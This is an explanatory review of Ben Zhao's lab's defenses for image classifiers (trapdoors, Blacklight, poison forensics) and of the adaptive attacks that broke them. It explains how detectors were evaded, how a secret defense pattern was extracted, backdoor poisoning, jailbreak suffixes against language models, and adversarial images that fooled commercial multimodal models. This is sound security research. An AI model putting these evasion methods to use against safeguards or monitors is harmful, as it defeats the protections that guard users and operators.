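# Ben Zhao's defenses against adversarial examples and data poisoning: trapdoors, Blacklight and poison forensics

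## The attacks, and how a defense against them is tested

Ben Zhao is a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who studies machine learning security. Between 2019 and 2022, his group published three defenses for neural networks, the kind of model used for most image recognition. Two, trapdoors and Blacklight, detect inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model. The third, poison forensics, finds corrupted training data after a model has failed.

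These defenses come from the SAND Lab (Security, Algorithms, Networking and Data), which Zhao runs with Heather Zheng. He came to the University of Chicago from UC Santa Barbara in 2017, according to the university's *Ben Zhao* page. Shawn Shan is the lead author on trapdoors, a project that dates from 2019. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020), the trapdoor paper, appeared at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in November 2020. Huiying Li is the lead author on Blacklight, which had a first version in June 2020. The final version, *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022), appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022), the traceback paper, appeared at the same symposium, with Shan as lead author. People outside the field are more likely to know the lab for Fawkes, which alters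 personal photos to disrupt facial recognition, and for Glaze and Nightshade, which artists use against generative AI.

### Adversarial examples

Take a classifier F that receives an input x, say a photograph, and returns a label. An attacker looks for a small change e such that

F(x + e) = t, with ‖e‖ ≤ b

where t is a wrong label of the attacker's choosing and b is the perturbation budget, the largest change the rules of the test allow. The altered input x + e is an adversarial example. In the easier, untargeted version any wrong label will do.

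The bars around e stand for a distance, which researchers measure in several ways. One counts the pixels that changed, another is Euclidean distance, and the most common, the max-norm, is the largest change to any single pixel. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, illustrates the max-norm with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The usual budget, or largest change allowed, is 0.3 for MNIST, so a black pixel may brighten to 0.3 and a white one may darken to 0.7. A person can still read the digits after these changes. The budget also limits how accurate any defense can be. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey square, and since there are ten digits, no classifier can then score above 10%.

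Finding e is training run the other way round. A network's output depends smoothly on its pixels, so calculus gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a tiny change would bring the output closer to t. That set of directions is the gradient. In training, the images stay fixed and the gradient tells the programmer how to adjust the network's weights. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the workhorse of the field, takes many:

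xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ − α · sign(gradient of the loss at xₙ) )

The loss is a number that shrinks as the model grows more confident in t. PGD starts from a random point within the budget, moves every pixel a distance α in the direction that lowers the loss, returns any pixel that has exceeded the budget to its edge (the Clip step), and repeats, often for hundreds of steps. A variant by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, usually written CW, has no fixed budget. It minimises the size of e and the loss together, and searches for the balance between them that gives the smallest change that still makes the model output t.

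### What the attacker can see and touch

PGD needs the model's gradient, which can't be computed without the weights. An attack by someone who can read the architecture and weights is called a white-box attack. Such attacks are realistic even though companies guard their models, because weights leak and many firms build on models that anyone can download.

In a query-based black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs, look at the outputs and adjust the next input. If the service returns a probability for each label, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the image in random directions and noting which changes raise the probability of t. If it returns only a label, the attacker can use a slower method, which starts from a picture that really belongs to class t and gradually changes it towards the original x, keeping the label t at every step. Li and colleagues estimate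 that one adversarial example takes roughly a thousand to a million queries, nearly all of them close copies of one another. Such attacks have still worked against commercial systems, including Google's Cloud Vision service.

An attacker who lacks the target model's weights can also avoid querying it heavily, because adversarial examples often transfer: an image that fools one network tends to fool others that different people trained on different data. The attacker can run a white-box attack on their own model and submit only the resulting image to the target. Blacklight does not address this kind of attack, and its paper suggests pairing it with defenses that do.

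Data poisoning happens before the model is finished. Companies buy training data or outsource its collection, and someone in the supply chain can insert corrupted samples. Shan and colleagues cite a survey in which industry practitioners ranked poisoning as the most worrying threat to their machine-learning systems.

The classic result of poisoning is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen label whenever a trigger pattern appears. For example, an attacker might choose a yellow sticker as the trigger, paste it onto a random subset of the training images, label all of those "speed limit", and mix them in with the rest. The trained model reads ordinary road signs correctly, so routine testing doesn't reveal the backdoor, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. The model's owner can use the same method for their own purposes, which is how trapdoors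 are added to a model. Zhao, Lopes and Zheng call this idea "backdoor as a defense" in *Hidden Rules in Neural Networks as Attacks and Adversarial Defenses*.

The sticker attack is dirty-label poisoning, because the attacker controls the labels as well as the images, and anyone who looks can see that a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is an error. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can change only the images, and every label stays plausible. Some clean-label attacks still plant a trigger. Others have no trigger and aim to make the trained network misclassify one particular, unaltered image. They adjust the poison images until the network's internal activations for them surround those for the target image, so that the network learns to give the target the wrong label. Most of these triggerless attacks work well only if the attacker knows the network that the victim is building on. All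 of the poisoning attacks need a sufficient number of bad samples, and each sample on its own has very little effect, so it is hard to identify the ones responsible afterwards.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector gives every input a suspicion score. Four adversarial inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If the detector flags every score above 0.5, it catches three of the four attacks, a detection rate of 75%, and flags one of the five harmless inputs, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 50%. AUC summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly picked adversarial input scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one. Here the adversarial input scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.85, compared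 with 0.5 for random guessing.

A detector with a good AUC can still be useless, because harmless inputs vastly outnumber attacks in real traffic. Li and colleagues report that Facebook's content moderation systems handle 300 million images a day, so a false positive rate of 1% would mean three million false alarms daily. Some published detectors have done far worse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested two of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. To catch 70% of attacks, the detectors also flagged 40% of the harmless images.

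Blacklight and poison forensics need slightly different measures. A query-based attack is a long sequence of queries, so in the first version of their paper Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) measured both the share of attacks that the defense detects before they succeed and the share of an attack's individual queries that it flags. The second measure matters because an attacker who loses one account can continue from another, using the answers already collected. The measures for forensics are precision (the share of the data flagged as poison that really is poison) and recall (the share of the poison that is found). Precision matters more for forensics because a false positive may lead to an accusation against an innocent data supplier.

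### Why the attacker must know about the defense

These numbers mean little unless we know what sort of attacker produced them. Carlini and Wagner showed this with ten detectors from seven papers. One, by Gong and colleagues, was a second network trained to tell natural images from adversarial ones. On MNIST, it caught 98% of the examples produced by a strong attack when the attacker didn't know about the detector.

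Carlini and Wagner then considered an attacker who knew about the detector. They combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with an extra label, "adversarial", which scores highest exactly when the detector would flag the input. Fooling both networks at once then becomes an ordinary targeted attack on the combined classifier, which off-the-shelf gradient descent can carry out. The attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only about 10%. The other nine detectors were also beaten, each by an attack tailored to it, although two of the ten made attacks noticeably harder on simple datasets.

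An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense by someone who knows how it works. Security researchers insist on testing defenses this way because an informed attacker may succeed where an uninformed one fails. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker has to find only one that does.

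Their own paper examined nine defenses that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted in 2018. Seven of them relied on spoiling the gradient, for instance by passing each image through a clean-up step that cannot be differentiated. PGD then fails, so the defense looks robust. But a clean-up step returns nearly the same image it received, so the attacker can run it as normal and, when computing the gradient, pretend that it does nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough for the attack. With this and related tricks, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

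After that, nearly everyone who proposed a defense tested it with adaptive attacks, but this helped less than hoped. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen recent defenses they examined, though almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation. The defenders' usual mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were mostly simpler than those the defenders had tried, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses, so Tramèr and colleagues doubt that anyone can automate this kind of testing. One technique they used repeatedly threatens any detector that inspects a network's internal activations, as trapdoors do. The attacker picks a natural image of another class and alters x until its activations match that image's, so the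 activations look ordinary to the detector.

The same pattern appeared after that paper. In 2024 Carlini, who had by then broken more than 30 published defenses, broke one that a leading security conference had just accepted. The defense's paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, but no defense can exceed 10% at that budget because an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. Changing one line of the paper's code reduced the accuracy to zero.

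Robustness to adversarial examples is still unsolved in 2026. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD against publicly available image models and submitted the resulting images to that spring's commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, without access to their weights. They made hundreds of attempts to get the systems to mistake one person for another or pass indecent images, and between 22% and 100% succeeded, depending on the model and the task. In one demonstration, Grok misidentified a doctored photograph of a death cap as an edible oyster mushroom and said it was suitable for soup. However, the noise was sometimes visible, and halving the usual budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255 made the misidentification attacks fail almost entirely.

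Adversarial training has held up best. It involves generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the model their correct labels. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for the leading model of this kind, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8 levels. At the same budget, the robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) had 27–64% accuracy under attack, compared with 82–94% on clean images. The sample may not include the record holder, but its best model still got more than a third of the attacked images wrong, even though they are thumbnails in only ten classes.

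Because of the early part of this record, Shan and Zhao's group let the attacker compute an adversarial example and try to recognise it on arrival, rather than trying to make such examples impossible to compute. Trapdoors check each input at run time, using a filter on the model's internal activations. They assume an attacker who has the model's weights but neither the filter nor the training data. Blacklight compares each new query with earlier ones from any account, so it can stop an attack before the attacker has a finished adversarial example. Poison forensics starts after an attack has caused a misclassification. It uses the misclassified input, the model and the full training set, up to half of which the attacker may have corrupted, to trace the error back to the training samples responsible.

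## How trapdoors catch adversarial examples, and how they were broken

A trapdoor is a backdoor that a model's owner plants to draw in attacks and recognise them. Shan and colleagues reasoned that an attacker running PGD moves downhill on the loss and will settle for any low point. If the owner creates a wide, deep low point close to every image, the attacker will probably end up there, and the owner already knows what activations the resulting image produces inside the network.

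### Building the trap

Suppose the owner of a road-sign classifier wants to stop attackers from passing off other signs as "speed limit". The owner picks a patch of random noise, in the simplest version a 6 × 6 pixel square in the bottom right corner, and blends it into copies of other signs from the training set. Each pixel in the square becomes

x′ = (1 − κ) · x + κ · δ

where δ is the noise value and κ, the mask ratio, is usually 0.1. A pixel of brightness 100 under a noise value of 200 becomes 110, so the square is faint. The owner labels all these copies "speed limit" and trains the model to minimise

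ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · ℓ(t, F(x + Δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on a clean image x with its true label y. The second is the loss on the same image with the trapdoor Δ added and the protected label t as the target, and λ sets the weight of this second term. To protect every label, the owner adds one such term per label, each with its own trapdoor of five small squares scattered over the image. Shan and colleagues put 1,283 trapdoors into one face recognition model. Protecting all labels lengthened training by at most half.

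After training, the owner runs many images with the trapdoor through the network and records the activations just before the final output step. Their average is the trapdoor signature, S. When a new input arrives, a filter takes the signature for whatever label the model has just given it, and computes the cosine similarity between that signature and the input's own activations g:

cos(g, S) = (g · S) / (‖g‖ ‖S‖)

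The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, a toy network with three neurons might have the signature (0, 3, 4). A genuine speed limit sign produces the activations (4, 3, 0), so its similarity is 9 / (5 × 5) = 0.36. A doctored stop sign produces (0, 4, 3), which gives 24 / 25 = 0.96. The owner sets the threshold by scoring images known to be clean. If 95% of them score below 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 has a false positive rate of 5%. With that threshold, the filter flags the doctored stop sign and passes the genuine speed limit sign.

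### What the theorems prove

Shan and colleagues support this design with two theorems. Suppose that adding the trapdoor to an image produces the label t with probability at least 1 − μ. By the first theorem, an attacker's image with nearly the same activations as a trapdoored image also produces t with at least that probability. The second theorem covers attackers whose images come from a different distribution than the owner's. If the probability of any event differs by at most ρ between the two distributions, the bound becomes 1 − (μ + ρ). For example, if the trapdoor works 99% of the time and ρ is 0.05, an attack that resembles the trapdoor succeeds at least 94% of the time.

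This shows that resembling the trapdoor is enough for an attack to succeed. Detection requires the converse, that every successful attack resembles the trapdoor, and the theorems don't prove it. Shan and colleagues concede this under the heading "Limitations" and rely on experiments to support the converse. They are less careful in their abstract, where they write that they prove attack inputs will have activations very similar to those of trapdoors. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats this stronger claim. The difference matters because training in a trapdoor adds a weakness without necessarily removing the natural ones, and an attacker needs to find only one that doesn't resemble the trapdoor.

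### Tests against standard attacks and trapdoor removal

The experiments covered six attacks, including PGD, CW and the fast gradient sign method, on four datasets (MNIST's handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10's small photographs, and faces from YouTube). With every label protected, the filter caught at least 94% of adversarial examples for every combination of attack and dataset at a false positive rate of 5%, and at least 88.3% at a rate of 2%. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.04%. The activations were also consistent with the explanation. On a trapdoored traffic-sign model, the activations of adversarial images were visibly more similar to the signature than those of clean images, while an ordinary model showed no clear difference.

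Trapdoors also caught high-confidence CW attacks, which had defeated an earlier detector, LID, that looks at the local geometry of a network's activations. CW's confidence setting controls how far the attack pushes an image past the point where its label flips. When Shan and colleagues raised it from 0 to 50, LID's detection rate fell below 2%, while trapdoors caught 97–100% of attacks at every setting they tried. Their explanation is that a higher-confidence attack is less likely to get stuck in a minor local minimum and more likely to follow the large shortcut the owner has planted.

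None of these attackers knew about the trapdoors. An attacker who did might try to remove them from a copy of the model with existing backdoor-removal tools, compute an adversarial example on that copy and submit it to the original. Pruning rarely used neurons lowered the model's normal accuracy by more than 32%, and fewer than 5% of the resulting attacks succeeded. Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector from Zhao's lab, searches for labels that stand out, so it found nothing when every label had a trapdoor. Attackers who trained a substitute model on the target's outputs copied the trapdoors too, and the filter caught over 95% of their attempts.

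Shan and colleagues then gave the attacker the exact trapdoor to make the model unlearn. Unlearning cut the trapdoor's success rate from 99% to about 2%. The filter caught only 7.42% of the adversarial examples made with the cleaned traffic-sign model, but across all the models tested, at most 6.7% of such examples fooled the trapdoored model. Even when the attacker used the clean model from before the trapdoors were added, at most 3% of the adversarial examples fooled the trapdoored model.

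That last result surprised Shan and colleagues, and it may not hold in general. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020), which proposes a related decoy defense, reports high transfer from an ordinary model to a trapdoored one, using different attacks. If that is right, an attacker who can train a good clean model could use it to get around the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the training data. Training such a model without that data is harder, but far from impossible for common tasks.

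### Carlini's break

After the conference had accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defense, and the lab sent him its code. He recorded his screen from the moment he opened the code, then published the recording with a voiceover in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (2020). The recording lasts about two and a half hours. He spent about the first 45 minutes setting up his tools and checking that plain PGD reproduced the trapdoor paper's results.

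He then gave the attack a second goal. The image had to fool the classifier, and its activations had to look unlike the signature. The usual way to pursue two goals is to minimise a weighted sum:

(loss for the classifier) + λ · (similarity to the signature)

At 72 minutes the detector was doing worse than random guessing. The written account, *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), gives an AUC of 0.46 for this attack. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula and claimed an AUC of 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attacks, even with a budget 6.3 times larger. Carlini couldn't explain why his version worked and theirs hadn't. The weight does need careful tuning, and he found by trial that 5 was too small, 10 was too large and 8 worked.

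A weighted sum lets success at one goal offset failure at the other. Suppose each goal has a score and the attack works only if both scores are below zero. One candidate image scores −5 on detection and +1 on classification, and another scores −1 on both. With equal weights the totals are −4 and −2, so gradient descent favors the first image, even though the model still labels it correctly. The attacker has used the budget to make the image far less suspicious than necessary. Changing λ may make the attack work on this image but fail on the next, and the best value can even shift during a single search.

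Carlini's improved attack drops the weight and alternates between the goals. If the model still labels the current image correctly, the next step aims at misclassification. Otherwise, it aims to lower the similarity to the signature. The two goals often conflict, and then each step undoes the last. Carlini therefore removed the part of each misclassification step that would make the image easier to detect. For example, if moving up and to the right leads to misclassification but moving up raises the similarity, the attack moves only to the right.

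This lowered the AUC to 0.02 while staying within the original budget of 8 brightness levels. An AUC that low means nearly every adversarial image looked less like the trapdoor than the clean photographs did. At a false positive rate of 10%, the detector caught none of the attacks. Flagging unusually low similarity instead would help only briefly, because an attacker who knew about the change could aim for a similarity in the normal range.

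Carlini had used the signature, which the owner is supposed to keep secret, but an attacker with the model's weights can estimate it. They run an ordinary attack on many images and average the activations that the resulting adversarial examples produce. Because the trapdoor attracts ordinary attacks, this average is close to the real signature, and a more effective trapdoor makes the estimate more accurate. The attacker then runs the alternating attack with the estimate in place of the signature.

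Shan and colleagues described both attacks in the final version of their paper, credited Carlini, and wrote that each "effectively" breaks the basic defense. On MNIST, an attacker who knew the signature got past the filter nearly 90% of the time. They had already found that about 900 neurons, picked at random from almost any layers of the traffic-sign model, made as good a signature as a whole layer. They therefore tried a repair in which the owner compares inputs on a small random subset of neurons and keeps changing the subset, with almost no overhead, so that the attacker can't be sure which activations to disguise. With 5% of the neurons, the attack's success rate on MNIST fell to 40%, though an attacker who fails can try again. Planting several trapdoors per label added little against an attacker who knew the signature. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary.

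### The attack on randomised trapdoors

Carlini left open whether the repaired version could be broken, and a group of Berkeley students worked on the question with him the following year. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) turned the alternating attack into a general method and named the problem it solves "perturbation waste". Their version also protects the classification goal during detection steps, so neither kind of step disturbs the other. They used it to beat four published detectors, including the trapdoor defense with neuron randomisation.

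Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the lab's pretrained CIFAR-10 model, choosing a wrong label at random for each image. An attack counted as a success only if the model gave that label and the filter failed to flag the image. At a false positive rate of 5% and a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, the success rate was 100%, compared with the 2% the lab had reported. The attacks took a few minutes on one graphics card. To rule out an error in converting the model to different software, the researchers sent their adversarial examples to the lab, which confirmed that the images evaded detection.

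The students assumed an attacker who can read both the model and the detector, while the trapdoor paper assumes the detector stays secret. Shan and colleagues' assumption is reasonable, because a company can make its model public but keep the filter on its own server, and can train in new trapdoors if the filter leaks. But anyone with the model's weights can estimate the signature without seeing the detector, so the basic trapdoor fails even under the lab's own assumptions.

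The random subset of neurons is a better secret, since it appears nowhere in the weights. Bryniarski and colleagues describe using the same subset for the signature and the check, and don't mention changing it between queries, as Shan and colleagues had proposed. Their result therefore doesn't show how well a constantly changing subset would work against an attacker who can't see it. The main evidence that it would help is the drop to 40% on MNIST, which is weak evidence, since MNIST is the easiest of the four datasets. Zhao's group doesn't seem to dispute the general verdict. In the 2022 Blacklight paper, Li and colleagues, who include Shan and Zhao, list honeypots among the white-box defenses and write that later attacks have beaten nearly all of them.

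### Later uses of the idea

Other researchers have kept planting decoys in models, often against different attacks. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) moved trapdoors to text classifiers, where an attacker looks for a universal trigger, a short phrase that flips the label of any text it is added to. The owner trains the model to associate decoy phrases with labels, such as "queen gambit" with "positive", so that the attacker's search finds them. A second classifier is trained to recognise these phrases from the network's last layer. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) got past it with triggers designed to look like ordinary text to the second classifier.

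Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023), in *AI-Guardian*, used a backdoor to correct the model's answers instead of luring attackers. The server overwrites part of every incoming image with a secret pattern. The model has learned to give scrambled labels to images with this pattern, for example "7" for every 3, and the server unscrambles them. An adversarial example computed without the pattern should stop working once the server adds the pattern. Zhu and colleagues reported that this cut the success rate of attacks from 97.3% to 3.2% and reduced accuracy by 0.9%. They acknowledged that the owner had to keep the pattern secret.

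*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes how Carlini extracted the defense's hidden pattern. The server overwrites the pixels in a hidden region, so an attacker can map the region by changing one pixel at a time and noting which changes don't affect the output. This takes 785 queries for a 28 × 28 digit. The attacker can infer the scrambling from the model, because each digit is unusually easy to turn into its scrambled partner, and then recover the pattern by gradient descent. Each stage worked perfectly on all 100 models that Carlini trained to test it, and the attack reduced the real defense's robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged the break.

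GPT-4 wrote all the code for that attack under Carlini's direction. He compared this to supervising the Berkeley students, who were undergraduates with no background in the subject, and thought he could have written the code faster himself. Two years later, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break defenses on their own. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses in the collection. Florian Tramèr, a co-author of the paper, had doubted in 2020 that anyone could automate this work.

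Trapdoors have worked better for protecting private training data. In a model inversion attack, someone with the weights of a face recognition system reconstructs a person's face by searching for the face that the model most confidently recognises as that person. *Trap-MID* (Liu and Chen, 2024) plants a faint trigger for each person, so that the search ends at some other face carrying the trigger. The original trapdoors didn't work for this purpose. Inversion attacks use image generators that produce natural-looking faces, so Liu and Chen had to train their triggers to blend in with real photographs.

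The defense cut the success rate of PLG-MI, the strongest inversion attack at the time, from 96% to 6%, measured by how often an independent classifier matched a reconstruction to the right person. It also lowered the model's own accuracy from 86% to 81%. It was much weaker against LOMMA, which first trains copies of the model on ordinary images. Those images don't contain the triggers, so the copies don't learn them, and one version of the attack still succeeded 61% of the time, down from 79%. An adaptive attacker who knew the trapdoor signatures also reconstructed faces more faithfully, though Liu and Chen found that their defense still beat the alternatives. They also proved that more effective and more natural triggers are more likely to mislead an attacker, but noted that this doesn't guarantee an attacker will always be misled.

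By 2026 the idea had reached language models. *Let Them Steal* (2026) uses honeypots to divert attackers who try to copy a model by querying it. It cites trapdoors as a forerunner, but wrongly describes them as a defense against such copying. *Snare* (2026) is closer to the original. It defends against jailbreak suffixes, which are strings of often meaningless text that attackers optimise and append to a harmful question so that a model trained to refuse will answer it. The defender builds trap suffixes that reshape the loss the attacker is trying to minimise. The attacker's search then either gets stuck in a false minimum or finds a working suffix with a recognisable fingerprint, which the defender can trace.

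## How Blacklight detects attacks from similar queries, and how critics evaded it

Trapdoors failed against attackers who could read the model's weights. Blacklight protects models whose weights stay on the owner's server. It relies on the queries in a query-based attack being mostly near-copies of one another, which ordinary users rarely send. When Li and colleagues ran eight of these attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, consecutive queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than two photographs picked at random.

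Nicholas Carlini, who broke the trapdoor defense, had helped start this line of work. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), he, Steven Chen and David Wagner argued that a stateful defense, which keeps track of past queries, gives the defender a new advantage.

### Why monitoring accounts fails

Their system, Stateful Detection, uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. It compares each new query with the 50 most similar ones from the same account and bans the account if their average distance from the new query is too small. PRADA, an earlier system for catching people who copy a model, also works account by account. It flags an account when the distances between its queries no longer follow the pattern of normal use.

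In Li and colleagues' tests, Stateful Detection took 52 to 54 queries to detect an attack and PRADA took 111 to 115. An attacker who opens a new account after each ban loses only the query that triggered the ban. In one attack against Stateful Detection, 322 of the 328 queries got answers and the attack succeeded. Neither system lowered the success rate of any of the eight attacks on CIFAR-10. An attacker can also avoid bans by finding out roughly how many queries an account can send before it is banned and stopping short of that number.

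Treating all users as one account would fix this, but the defense would then have to compare each query with every user's past queries. With a million stored queries, Stateful Detection took 12 seconds per image and PRADA took 3.4 seconds, while the model itself took 50 milliseconds.

### How the fingerprint works

Blacklight ignores accounts and reduces each image to a fingerprint that is quick to look up. It starts by rounding the pixel values coarsely:

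Q(x) = ⌊ ((x + salt) mod 255) / q ⌋

Here q is the step size, normally 50, and the salt is a secret random image that shifts every value by a different amount. For example, a brightness of 120 with a salt of 17 gives 137, which becomes 2 when divided by 50 and rounded down. If the attacker raises the brightness to 123, the result is still 2. A change alters the result only if it crosses a boundary between steps, and the salt hides where the boundaries are.

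Blacklight then joins the rows of the image end to end and slides a window along them, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, so a window of 20 values gives 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 overlapping windows. For ImageNet and MNIST, the window is 50 values. A one-way hash function, with a second secret salt, turns each window into a large number. Changing any value in the window produces an unrelated number, and an attacker can't recover the window from its number.

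The 50 highest hash values become the fingerprint. Since hash values are effectively random, an attacker can't predict which windows will produce the top 50, but two nearly identical images will share most of them. If a new query shares more than 25 hashes with any single earlier query, Blacklight flags and rejects it.

Suppose an attacker's change alters D of the 3,053 hashes. The expected overlap between the old and new fingerprints is then about

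50 × (1 − D/3053)

One changed value sits in at most 20 windows, so D is at most 20 and the overlap is still about 49.7. Ten scattered changes reduce it to about 46.7. To bring the overlap down to 25, the attacker has to alter half of all the hashes.

Many attacks change every value a little, which is harder to absorb. If every value moves by one brightness level, about 2% of them cross a boundary, and the fingerprints still share about 31 hashes. If every value moves by three levels, the expected overlap is only about 12. Blacklight therefore catches very small steps reliably, but a somewhat larger step across the whole image can escape detection. The lab and its critics disagree about whether an attack can still make progress with steps that large.

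### Detection, false alarms and cost

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on MNIST, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 starting images per attack (500 for ImageNet). Attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels out of 255, except for some attacks on MNIST that needed more. Blacklight detected every attack, usually after two to eight queries. When it refused to answer the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Without it, a fast attack called HSJA succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image after about 1,200 queries on average. The zero success rate is less impressive for some other attacks, since the slowest succeeded on only 1% of MNIST images with no defense.

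For seven of the attacks, Blacklight flagged more than 96% of the individual queries. The Boundary attack was the exception. It starts from an image of the target class, and its steps take longer to become small. Blacklight flagged only about 64% of its queries on three datasets and 95% on ImageNet, but the attack still never succeeded, even with a million queries.

Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of a million ImageNet photographs. At Facebook's scale, that rate would mean about 1.1 million refused queries a day, though refusing a query does less harm than banning an account. It wrongly flagged 1.74% of frames from YouTube videos, after the researchers had removed exact duplicates. An ordinary image-matching hash flagged 67% of the video frames.

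Blacklight can perform much worse on other footage. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, fed it sequences of 50 stills from camera feeds in which the background hardly changed. With its recommended settings, Blacklight flagged at least 96% of the sequences as attacks. A company that classifies security footage could hardly use it with those settings.

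Blacklight needs little computing time or storage. On an ordinary processor it took 4 to 8 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, regardless of how many queries it had stored, up to a million. A graphics card cut that to 0.4 milliseconds. A million fingerprints take up about 2 GB. The lab also adapted the method to text by replacing each word of a film review with a list of numbers representing its meaning, then hashing the result. This version stopped all three attacks tested, from the second query on, with a false positive rate of 0.49%.

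### The lab's own attempts to evade it

An attacker who knows about Blacklight will try to make the queries less alike. Li and colleagues argue that this undermines the attack, because the attacker needs the model's answers to similar images to learn how to change the image. Most of their tests supported this. Rotating or shifting the queries, or adding noise to them, either left them detectable or ruined the attack. Taking larger steps made the attacks fail before they became hard to detect.

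A larger perturbation budget helped the attacker. With a budget of 0.15 on CIFAR-10, Blacklight detected 75% of Boundary attacks and 55% of HSJA attacks, and with 0.2 it detected 40% of each. Lowering the threshold from 25 shared hashes to 15 restored most of the detection of Boundary attacks, but detection of HSJA attacks at the 0.2 budget stayed at 40%, and the false positive rate rose to 0.74%. The detection rates come from only 20 attempts each, and perturbations this large are easier for a person to see.

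The lab's most tailored attack exploited the windows by changing one well-placed value in every 20, which alters every hash as long as each change crosses a rounding boundary. The attacker sent pairs of similar queries and used the refusals to work out the step size and the window length. The attack succeeded up to 25% of the time with the rounding salt switched off, but never with it on. It failed even when the researchers gave the attacker the exact settings. Its queries got past the detector, but disguising them took such large changes that the search didn't converge. This is the best evidence for the lab's argument, although it covers only one way of disguising the queries.

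Blacklight has to clear its memory from time to time, so an attacker could stop at each refusal and resume after the next reset. With daily resets, the fastest attack would still take about three years. Li and colleagues conceded that their defense is "not future-proof", since it would fail against an attack that didn't need such similar queries.

### Learning from refusals

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues published that attack the following year in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). They observed that attackers can learn something from every refusal about which queries the defense treats as similar. Their method, OARS (oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling), uses this information to find the smallest change that avoids a refusal.

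First, the attacker sends noisy copies of an image and counts the refusals. If there are too many, they make the noise stronger, and if there are few, they make it weaker, narrowing the range each time. They set the size of the attack's steps the same way. They then run an ordinary attack with noise of about the strength they found, and whenever the service refuses a query, they draw another random variation and continue. The attacker doesn't need to know the salt, the window length or even which defense is running.

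OARS succeeds where the lab's tailored attack failed because it doesn't disguise each query by a fixed, large amount. Many attacks already rely on random noise. NES, for example, estimates the gradient by averaging the model's responses to many noisy copies of an input, and stronger noise makes that estimate rougher but often still usable. Stronger noise also helps the queries evade detection, and Blacklight's settings leave a range of noise strengths at which an attack can both avoid detection and make progress.

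Feng and colleagues confirmed that six standard attacks never succeeded against Blacklight, then added OARS to each. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) later repeated the test in *AdvQDet* while evaluating their own defense, as did Lee and colleagues, who tried two of the attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against Blacklight.

| Attack with OARS | CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues | ImageNet, Feng and colleagues | ImageNet, Wang and colleagues | ImageNet, Lee and colleagues |
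|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 97% | – | 100% | 89% | – |
| Square | 93% | 98% | – | 84% | 83% | – |
| HSJA | 82% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 93% | 35% |
| QEBA | 98% | 98% | – | 50% | 73% | – |
| SurFree | 81% | 92% | – | 93% | 87% | – |
| Boundary | 98% | 100% | 0% | 38% | 37% | 55% |

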